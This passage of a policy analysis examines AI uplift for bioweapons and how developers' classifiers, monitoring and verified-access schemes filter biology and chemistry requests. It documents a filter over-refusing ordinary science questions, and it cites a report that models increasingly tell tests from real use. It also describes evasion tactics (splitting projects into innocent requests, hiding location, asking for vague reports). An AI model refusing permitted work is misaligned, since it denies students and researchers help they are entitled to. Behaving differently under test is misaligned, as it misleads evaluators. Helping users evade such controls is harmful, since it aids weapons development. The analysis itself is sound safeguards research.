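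The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last few weeks, and AI companies have released far more capable models since. Users may also have become better at getting help from AI. In the trial, people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. But companies have put filters on many of their newest models, while the models in the trial had none. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

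The trial also didn't test obtaining supplies, setting up a laboratory, or any step after the production of a virus. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project.

### Tests on computers and on paper

AI made a much larger difference on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The models came from the same period as those in the laboratory trial. With AI, average accuracy more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of accuracy overstates the change.

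The gap was widest on a coding task, where the average score was 0.17 without AI and 0.78 with it. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The results on the written questions also come from just ten participants, who each answered many of them.

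AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Users' skill with the models can therefore also limit results, and uplift could rise as people learn to use the models better, even if the models don't improve.

Novices with AI did no better than those without it on a long virology design problem, scoring 0.53 against 0.58. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key published paper, and they suspect that this removed the step where AI would have helped most, finding the right source. An omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less certain. If Zhang and colleagues are right, much of the gain elsewhere came from searching and selecting, the earliest steps in the chain.

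Tests of written attack plans cover stages that researchers could not ethically try in a laboratory. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues assigned each participant an agent, a target and an attacker's persona. The participants planned the rest, from obtaining resources to releasing the agent and avoiding capture. Under the study's criteria, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, not chemical or biological ones.

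Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by RAND, a research institute, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without an AI model from 2023. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. Written plans are a limited test, because an expert can spot a missing step but can't tell whether the writer would have contaminated the culture.

Most of the evidence on specialised design tools is expert judgement. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* estimates that ESM3, a protein-design model, could ease four of the seven steps in its version of the chain: designing an agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. The paper calls these estimates subjective judgements, and it did not test whether people got further with the model than without it.

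According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those results do not show that the models give such help, and the stricter the test a company wants to pass, the more often it will be unable to rule it out. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

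### Chemistry

There is much less evidence for chemistry. The clearest published comparison of people with and without a model is Amazon's study, which found no material uplift. No laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues appears to have been done for chemistry, although researchers could run one with a harmless compound.

Some of the evidence people cite is about whether a model will help, not how useful its help would be. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in certain tests of computer use, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Even small help matters if every step counts, but the report doesn't indicate how much closer to a weapon that help would have brought anyone.

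The biology results don't necessarily apply to chemistry, because a poison, unlike an organism, does not reproduce. A chemist who has made a gram of a poison still has to obtain far more material and scale up production, and these steps may be the hardest. If so, AI help with a laboratory reaction could double the chance of success at that step without making a mass attack much more likely.

### Five cases from Anthropic

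All these studies used volunteers, and most used novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries.

| Subject | Help requested | How far the work had got | What Claude supplied |
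|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for research on making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A proposal, though later documents suggested that research was under way | Nothing for the application, which a classifier blocked; later, editing of research documents |
| Avian influenza | Planning, data analysis and writing for research on how the virus adapts to mammals | A very early plan, by a group that probably had samples of the virus | Mostly clerical help, from weaker models |
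| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant application on genes that disable immune defences | A proposal from a laboratory that described access to high-containment facilities | A complete draft in about an hour |
| Venom toxins | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Computer designs, with painkillers among the stated aims | Research help, largely unblocked |
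| Bacterial toxins and a viral protein | Redesign by computer, and progress reports | Computer designs within a national research programme | Research help and deliberately vague reports, largely unblocked |

Anthropic describes no work on delivering or releasing an agent in any of the five cases. The avian influenza project aimed most directly at an end product, a pathogen with greater pandemic potential, but it was still at the planning stage. A rule limited to end products would not have covered most of the help in these cases, which went into ideas, plans, data and documents.

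The cases do not measure uplift, since nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. A virologist can write a grant application without help, so saving days of drafting might make an experiment happen sooner without making it more likely to work. Anthropic judges that the uplift in the avian influenza case was limited. It presents the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for dual-use work and evade its controls to get them, not as evidence of an imminent threat. The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

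Anthropic points to signs including a military institute, hidden locations and the request for vague wording. It doesn't assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and notes that many scientists in the Soviet weapons programme did not know its purpose. That history is a fair reason not to treat a researcher's innocence as conclusive. But it also makes the suspicion of a weapons programme very hard to disprove, because innocent scientists would look the same whether or not their work served one.

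Outside experts disagree about what the cases mean. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, who read the report before publication. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, a considerably stronger claim than any Anthropic makes.

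Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the opposite view from Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. Koblentz notes that the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. In his view, the published details are not enough to tell whether the work was linked to a weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Hiding one's location might indicate secrecy, or just a scientist's wish to use the best tools. An unnamed specialist in AI and biosecurity also told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks.

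Koblentz's caution seems better supported by what Anthropic has published, though Weber may have seen unpublished evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion that only vetted users should get advanced help with biology, because it already offers a programme for such users. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching and publishing the cases, but objected that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks.

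The cases show why it is hard to write a rule for single requests. A person can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and a scientist with good intentions would send many of the same ones. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon. Leong writes that the danger comes from incremental and highly specialised help.

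### What sceptics say about skill, materials and public information

Sceptics argue that AI mostly helps with parts of the work that were never the main obstacle. Much laboratory skill is *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by watching and practising and can't easily put it into words. Warnings that technology would soon remove this obstacle predate chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, which calls several such fears "myths", quotes a 2003 prediction that the home molecular laboratory was not far off and a 2008 invitation to imagine people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages.

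The laboratory trial somewhat supports this view. More than 20 years after the first of those predictions, only nine of 153 novices completed the core sequence in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests the novices needed to see the work done. The AI users' belief that the models had helped them declined during the trial, while the internet users increasingly believed AI would have helped.

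But the trial also undermines the idea that tacit skill keeps novices out. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. The need for skill is therefore a much bigger obstacle at some steps than at others, and videos may lower that obstacle as much as chatbots do. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had the skill, so it was no obstacle to them.

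Materials are harder to get around, because a chatbot can't supply a pathogen or a tonne of chemicals. Montague (2023), replying to Sandberg and Nelson, argues that creating a high-consequence agent takes a research programme large enough to be detected, so governments should focus on intelligence gathering. If he is right, the main obstacle lies outside the conversation with the AI model, and refusing ordinary chemistry questions would add little protection. The argument is strongest for a new agent that only a large team could develop, weaker for a known agent, and weaker still where a laboratory already has samples. Controls on materials, including DNA-synthesis screening, also work better when fewer people can complete the other steps, because there are then fewer suspicious buyers to find.

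Another objection is that the information is already public. The virology problem in the study by Zhang and colleagues supports this, since AI gave no benefit once everyone had the right paper. On the other seven problem sets, however, novices without AI did much worse than those with it, even though they could use the whole public internet. People can have access to a fact without being able to find, recognise or apply it, especially if they have little training. A rule that exempts all public information therefore excludes some of the help with the best evidence of uplift, although that evidence comes from problems solved on a screen.

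## How filters draw the line

A usage policy can ban help with weapons in a single sentence because human readers fill in the details. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) explains that telling a model not to help make weapons gives it a principle, but a filter that sorts real conversations needs a specification that settles the boundary cases. The paper's specification for harassment alone is more than 300 lines long.

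### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic's specification, which it calls a *classifier constitution*, lists permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample for chemical weapons. The sample restricts content on acquiring and purifying "restricted chemicals" and scaling up their production. It permits listing common medications, explaining the properties of household chemicals and explaining high-school chemistry.

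The sample covers techniques such as purification only when they are applied to a restricted chemical, so purifying an ordinary drug is not covered. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar pair of examples, with college chemistry homework allowed and the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals restricted. Most industrial chemistry, including everything on Schedules 2 and 3, falls between those two examples and is harder to classify, but the full constitution has to either allow or restrict it.

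Sharma and colleagues then used the constitution to generate training data. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests for the permitted and restricted categories and then answered them. Software translated and reworded these examples to make them more varied. The researchers added harmless text and trained the classifier on the combined set.

A classifier trained this way learns from examples, so a gap in them can matter as much as a mistake in the rules. If the constitution permits vaccine work but few examples mention vaccines, the filter may still block a vaccine maker. Sharma and colleagues found that describing permitted categories as well as restricted ones was essential for limiting needless refusals. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* describes a system in which a language model instead reads the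 whole specification for every conversation. A new rule can then take effect without retraining, but reading hundreds of lines each time uses more computing power.

The constitution behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter whose weights anyone can download, covers many kinds of harm and has 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Of its 46 files, 17 describe only harmless content. The developers also assign risk tiers, which determine how wide a band of content near the boundary counts as harmless, so they decide part of the filter's strictness before training it.

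### Scores and cut-offs

A trained classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the developer chooses a *cut-off* above which the system acts. Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that estimates, after each word or part of a word, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It stops the answer once the estimate passes the cut-off, so a user may see only part of a reply.

Suppose a filter scores the four sample requests out of 100. The end product gets 98, the listed precursor 70, the unlisted technique 40 and the textbook question 2. With a cut-off of 30, the filter blocks the first three. Even if the usage policy stays the same, raising the cut-off to 50 allows the unlisted technique, and raising it to 80 also allows the listed precursor.

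Developers often choose the cut-off by how many harmless requests it would block. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. This is a sensible way to protect ordinary users, but WildChat presumably includes very few virologists, so the figure doesn't show how often the filter would block them.

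Cunningham and colleagues also divided the work between two classifiers. The first uses little computing power, checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first can have a low cut-off because a false alarm at that stage causes the user at most a short delay. In one version it passed on about 10% of traffic. The final version uses a *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes, and passes on about 5.5%, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. Anthropic reports that during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the complete system would have refused 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for the original.

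These percentages are shares of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology or chemistry. If 2% of requests were about biology and all wrong refusals were of those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean wrongly refusing 2.5% of biology requests.

Once a score passes the cut-off, the system can refuse, switch to a fallback model or send the exchange for review. Fable 5 falls back to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology. The switch hardly affects a student asking about cell division, because both models can answer the question well. It most affects a researcher who needs help that only the stronger model can give, which is also the kind of help Anthropic most wants to keep from an attacker.

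### The four zones

Anthropic's August 2026 post on Fable 5 divides biology requests into four zones, ordered from most to least harmful. The first is clearly harmful content. The second is dual-use content, which includes virology, toxicology and molecular design. The third is a *safety margin* of content that is very likely benign but that the filter blocks as a precaution. The fourth is clearly benign content.

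Some margin is probably unavoidable, because a classifier will give some harmless requests higher scores than some dual-use ones. A cut-off low enough to catch nearly all the dual-use requests will also catch those harmless ones. A classifier that distinguishes the two better needs a smaller margin.

When Fable 5 launched, the filter's boundary was so close to the benign end that it blocked almost all biology requests. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. The boundary moved into the safety margin, and fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. The filter still blocked the clearly harmful and dual-use zones. Anthropic's post about the update announced no change to the usage policy.

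In May 2025 Anthropic said the filters it was adding to Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, blocked "a narrow class of harmful information". Within about 15 months, the company had expanded the filters on its newest models to cover nearly all of biology, then partly narrowed them. Those changes probably mattered more to working biologists than any rewording of the usage policy over the same period.

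False positives include blocks in the safety margin but not blocks in the dual-use zone. The number of false positives can therefore fall sharply while drug developers and other professional researchers remain blocked.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system with more layers, including training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. In the company's tests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to severe biological requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones. It scored 0.978 for not refusing harmless requests, slightly worse than the 0.989 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

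OpenAI runs a fast classifier outside the model to check whether a conversation concerns biology or chemistry. If it does, the conversation goes to a *safety reasoner*, a language model trained to sort answers into a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk ones. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer if it detects a suspicious pattern. A second check then determines whether the answer can continue.

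The blocked category includes intermediate production steps. OpenAI's examples are troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. A user could ask for help with any of these without mentioning a weapon, so the filter covers more than OpenAI's usage policy does.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that covers more dual-use requests, and it can switch this boundary on for users its systems flag as high risk. Two people could therefore ask the same question under the same policy and get different answers.

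Adding layers that can each block a request stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, both layers miss 0.25% of the harmful requests, but at least one blocks nearly 2% of the harmless ones. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less alike. A two-stage check, in which both classifiers must flag a request before the system blocks it, wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones.

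An outside test by SecureBio found the same trade-off. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Some of the remaining gap may come from OpenAI and SecureBio drawing the line in different places, rather than from error.

### Ten harmful requests in a million

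Even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10 of every million biology requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9 or 10 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

The general formula for the chance that a flagged request is harmful is

P(harmful | flag) = (c × b) / (c × b + w × (1 − b))

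where b is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and w is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. With these numbers, the answer is about 0.095%, or roughly 1 in 1,050.

A chance that low may justify a fallback to a weaker model, which inconveniences most users only slightly, but it would not justify closing an account or calling the police. People also could not check every flag, because at ten minutes each, the flags from one million requests would take about 1,700 hours to review.

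Now suppose the company widens the restricted category to include intermediate steps that attackers share with ordinary researchers. The attackers also sent 30 requests about those steps, which the narrow rule allowed, so there are now 40 harmful requests to catch. But legitimate researchers sent 50,000 requests about the same steps. The filter can't distinguish between the two groups, so it flags 95% of both. It still wrongly flags 1% of requests outside the category.

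| Rule | Errors outside the category | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Legitimate flags per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1% | 9 or 10 | About 10,000 | About 1,050 |
| Narrow | 0.1% | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 | About 105 |
| Including shared steps | 1% | 38 | About 57,000 | About 1,500 |
| Including shared steps | 0.1% | 38 | About 48,450 | About 1,275 |

The wider rule catches about four times as many harmful requests as the narrow one and blocks nearly six times as many legitimate ones. The bigger difference is that better engineering helps the wide rule much less. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 90% of the legitimate flags under the narrow rule but only 15% under the wide one, because most of the legitimate requests that the wide rule blocks are inside the restricted category.

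Whether blocking 28 or 29 more harmful requests justifies blocking 47,000 more legitimate ones depends on how much answering the harmful requests would have helped an attacker and how much the blocks harm everyone else. A real company would also have to guess the first number in the calculation, because it can count the requests its filter flags but not the harmful ones that get through.

### What a single request reveals

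A request about a shared step is weak evidence of the sender's intent. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and such a user is 20 times as likely as anyone else to ask about a particular technique. The chance that a user who asks about it once is planning an attack is then only about 1 in 5,000.

If the same user asks about three such techniques, and each question is independent evidence, the chance rises to about 7%. But the questions are rarely independent, because someone who asks about one technique is likely to ask about the others. A scientist who studies a dangerous virus may need all three for her job, so the combination may only show that the user is a virologist.

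OpenAI gives another reason to look at patterns. It hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps, so it is less concerned about one dangerous answer getting past one layer. This is plausible for a novice, who may get stuck at almost any step, but less so for an expert who has trouble with only one step and may need only one good answer.

### Reviewing conversations and accounts

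The simplest way to add context is to read the question and answer together. An answer that gives only a temperature and a time could be about baking bread or growing a pathogen. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that read both, testers found fewer than half as many serious failures per attempt. The new filter used about 50% more compute, and partly for this reason the researchers later put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it.

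Companies can also examine a conversation after it ends, when speed matters less. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan combined real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones. Since June 2026, its newer models have also assessed their own conversations, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. After answering, the model writes a short note, hidden from the user, on whether the exchange may involve harm, what kind and how urgent it is. The note can lead to an investigation but does not block anything.

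On Fable 5, these notes picked out 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both missed. Business Today also reports a false-positive rate of 1%. If that is the share of harmless conversations flagged by mistake, every million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags.

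Account-level review looks for patterns over a longer period. At OpenAI, a blocked response triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one. If an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI examines it further for escalation or repeated attempts to get practical help that the policy forbids. The company can then monitor the account more closely, apply a stricter filter, suggest that the user apply for verified access or, in the most worrying cases, ban the user. Anthropic also acted at the account level in the five cases it published in September 2026, blocking multiple accounts, McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

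Counting flags is a poor way to identify attackers' accounts. A toxicologist who asks 40 harmless questions a week will get about 20 false alarms a year from a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions. An attacker who asks 15 harmful questions will get about 14 flags from a filter that catches 95% of them. The toxicologist looks worse unless the reviewer also considers how serious the flagged questions were and what share of each user's questions were flagged. If the filter covers steps common to legitimate research and weapons work, it may flag nearly all of the toxicologist's questions. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" for dual-use work.

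Reviewers may not know whose requests they are reading, because many people reach a model through another company's product and thousands of users may appear to the AI developer as one customer. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off everyone else, but it can also link that person's questions over time.

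The longer the period a review covers, the more conversations the AI company has to store. A drug company's conversations may contain unpublished compounds and patent plans, and a patient's may contain a diagnosis. According to Business Today, Anthropic's self-assessments use only conversations the company has already processed under its existing data policies, but it may keep flagged ones for investigation. When harm is rare, most flags are likely to be mistaken, so many of the conversations it keeps could belong to people who did nothing wrong.

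Some business customers avoid this by having the AI company store nothing, which is known as zero data retention. This protects trade secrets but prevents the AI company from comparing a customer's questions from one month to the next. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a compromise in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic claims that this gives the same privacy as storing nothing while still preventing misuse, and planned to phase it in from autumn 2026. It seems well suited to a bank or hospital that wants to catch a rogue employee, but it may work less well when the institution itself is under suspicion, because investigators would presumably need the institution's cooperation to read the records.

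## Legitimate work caught by broad restrictions, and verified access as a remedy

Attackers are so rare that nearly everyone a biology filter blocks is a student, patient, doctor or scientist. How much a block harms these people depends on what they were trying to do and what they get instead of an answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 provides evidence on both, because the company launched it with a filter it knew was too broad and narrowed the filter two months later.

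### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model for vetted partners. It promoted Fable 5 partly as a tool for scientists and claimed a big lead over other platforms in drug discovery and research, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The public could not use much of that ability because Fable 5's filter sent almost every biology question to an older model, Opus 4.8.

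Complaints appeared within a day. Silicon Canals reports that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider saw the filter divert questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms, prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) and "What are mitochondria". A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling found that the filter fired at the start of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even when the only typed message was "Hello". The cause is unclear, but programming tools often send a model the user's project instructions along with the typed message, so the filter may have reacted to text about diseases in those instructions.

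Anthropic had expected some of this. It argued at launch that blocking only requests close to weapons was no longer enough for a model this good at science. Its August post adds that the alternative was to hold the model back while it improved the filter, which Anthropic says would have delayed general release by weeks or months. That delay would also have affected people who don't work in biology, such as programmers.

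That is a reasonable defence of launching with a broad filter, but it doesn't justify diverting questions about mitochondria, which any textbook covers and the weaker model answered anyway. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The day after the launch, Anthropic said it was working to reduce false positives and that approved biologists could use Mythos 5 instead.

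Anthropic then withdrew both models because of the American export order. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back only for approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Biologists outside the US could therefore use only Fable 5, which blocked biology requests, even though Mythos 5 was the model meant for biologists. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the filter kept blocking users' harmless requests while Anthropic adjusted it, and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

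The revision of 7 August let Fable 5 handle everyday health and education requests. Users could ask it to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and clinicians could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Of the four sample requests, the revision mainly helped the one for textbook knowledge.

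Anthropic's figure of 85% fewer biology fallbacks isn't broken down by type of user, so professionals may not have benefited. Suppose users send 1,000 biology requests a week, 100 of them from virologists, toxicologists and drug designers, and the launch filter diverted all 1,000. An 85% cut leaves 150 diversions. If these include all 100 of the professionals' requests, diversions for everyone else would have fallen from 900 to 50, and the professionals would have seen no change.

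### What the measurements count

Several outside testers measured the launch filter before Anthropic withdrew the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects results from evaluation organisations, including Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is an informal, undated test, but its results are consistent with the launch filter.

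| Tester | What the model had to do | Share blocked or diverted | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal test | 120 multiple-choice questions in eight academic subjects | 43 questions (36%) | Only 15 questions per subject, at one moment |
| Artificial Analysis | An index of ten tests | About 8% of tasks | Covers much besides biology |
| Vals AI | Biology questions | Nearly 100% | Measures refusals, not what they cost the user |
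| Agents' Last Exam | Long computer tasks | About 35% of tasks | Includes blocks for cybersecurity |

These percentages differ largely because the testers asked about different subjects. In the informal test, the filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

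The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so the questions alone do not explain the blocks. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another about how many phases of matter can exist in equilibrium in a mixture.

In the informal test, the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. With so few questions, this could be chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap of four or more blocks in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. The test still gives good evidence that the filter could not separate ordinary teaching from research. The 11 virology blocks are weaker evidence of error, because the tester had expected the filter to cover virology.

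Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for the questions Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, which dropped it from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

With the fallback, users evidently lost little on exam questions, but they lost a lot when the model refused and there was no fallback. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% because so few of its tasks touched the filtered subjects, so an average over all kinds of work is nearly useless to a biologist who wants to know whether a model will answer.

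Agents' Last Exam tests longer work, where switching models might matter more. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap.

Anthropic's newer figures suggest that safeguards now reduce performance only slightly outside sensitive biology. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its November 2026 model, compares Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. On a test of scientific computing, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic gives only the Mythos score for protein design, where a comparison would matter most to drug designers.

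Other developers' models also refuse harmless biology requests, though apparently much less often than Fable 5 did at launch. GPT-6 Astra refused nearly 5% of the requests that SecureBio classed as harmless, and Reflection's open model Beam refused about 3%. Other testers gave Fable 5 exam questions instead, so the rates don't show which company's filter is more accurate.

None of these tests used a representative sample of the questions professional chemists and biologists ask. A better test would use real requests from laboratories, have outside experts label them, and record whether researchers whose requests were blocked found another way to do the work.

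### What researchers and companies object to

**Research lost to broad restrictions** is easiest to see in molecular design. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5.1 designed 12 *binders*, molecules that attach firmly to a chosen protein, as many drugs do. Six were hits, whereas the usual rate of 10% to 15% would have produced one or two. Anthropic ran the test itself, and with so few molecules the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, but even a 20% hit rate would be valuable to a drug company.

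The filter may hinder these researchers more than the switch to a weaker model does. In Anthropic's November figures for binder design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5, a cheaper general model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A drug designer switched to an unrestricted Opus 5.5 would get nearly the same help, but could get almost none if the request also triggered that model's own safeguards. The small gap also weakens the case for fallbacks as a protection, since an attacker would get nearly the same help too if the weaker model answered freely.

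Drug companies have not led the public criticism. The pharmaceutical industry publication pharmaphorum attributed the backlash at launch to AI researchers. Large drug companies can negotiate directly with AI developers and show that they are legitimate, so they may have had less reason than graduate students to complain in public.

**Harm to defensive work** is a more serious objection, because a filter meant to prevent outbreaks can hinder people who respond to them. The disease modeller whose session failed on "Hello" worked in public health. The fields that stayed restricted in August include much of what a vaccine or antidote developer needs.

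Anthropic's fear of catastrophic misuse is a good reason not to give everyone AI help with virology, but it doesn't justify leaving known vaccine laboratories without access. The strength of the company's case therefore depends on how quickly those laboratories can get it. A laboratory that applies only after an outbreak begins could lose the weeks in which its work would help most.

Unclear boundaries make these losses harder to manage. In Anthropic's chat app, users saw a notice when a weaker model took over. In Claude Code, a separate log recorded the switch, so a scientist could mistakenly credit Fable 5 with analysis that Opus 4.8 had done. The informal test, also run through Claude Code, produced an error message instead of an answer. According to its write-up, one such error could halt a larger automated job.

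The message stated that the request appeared to violate the usage policy, which is alarming for a student who asked an innocent question about giraffes. It could easily have named the category and explained how to apply for access. Attackers would learn a little about where the boundary lies, but they can already learn that by noticing which questions are blocked.

Anthropic used this worry about attackers to justify hiding a separate restriction on work to develop advanced AI models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" that a company could reduce his access without telling him. Anthropic then agreed to make the restriction visible. Lambert's complaint also applies to any other filter, including one for biology, that reduces the quality of an answer without the user's knowledge.

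Chemists have had less attention than biologists. The launch filter blocked most of the college chemistry questions in the informal test, including one on infrared spectroscopy, a standard way of identifying compounds. Anthropic's August announcement concerned biology, and its 85% figure is for biology fallbacks. The company's access programme is for the life sciences. A chemist who develops medicines may well qualify, but one who makes pigments or battery materials would find it harder to justify an application.

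**Users may move to less guarded models.** Silicon Canals observed that competing models looked more attractive the longer Fable 5 declined to explain cell membranes. If researchers move to another company's model with similar monitoring, society loses very little. But if they download an open model, nobody can see how they use it, and the original service's filter no longer protects anyone from the few who mean harm.

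The objection is strongest where an open model is about as good at the task as the restricted one. Blocked users then give developers such as Reflection another argument for releasing open models. But where the open model is much weaker, an attacker who has to use it gets less help, and a company that dropped its filter to keep customers would restore the help the attacker had lost. The measurements at Fable 5's launch don't show how many users left or where they went.

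### Who gets verified access

Verified access gives vetted users a model with looser safeguards in a restricted field. It can succeed where a better classifier can't, because it uses evidence from outside the request. In the previous example, 30 harmful and 50,000 legitimate requests concerned the same laboratory steps, and the filter blocked 95% of both. Suppose verified researchers send 40,000 of the legitimate requests and one of the harmful ones, and the company lets them all through. The filter then blocks 9,500 legitimate requests instead of 47,500, and still blocks between 27 and 28 harmful ones.

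Anthropic was already exempting some users from its filters in 2025. According to its report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic vetted these users manually, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and complied with company policies, and how well it protected information. Anthropic has since made such access a formal product, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. These models still have safeguards, although news reports sometimes call Mythos unrestricted.

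OpenAI has two programmes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the first, which covers its mainline models. The second covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences, and has two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the difference between them.

| Programme | Who can get in | What opens | Monitoring |
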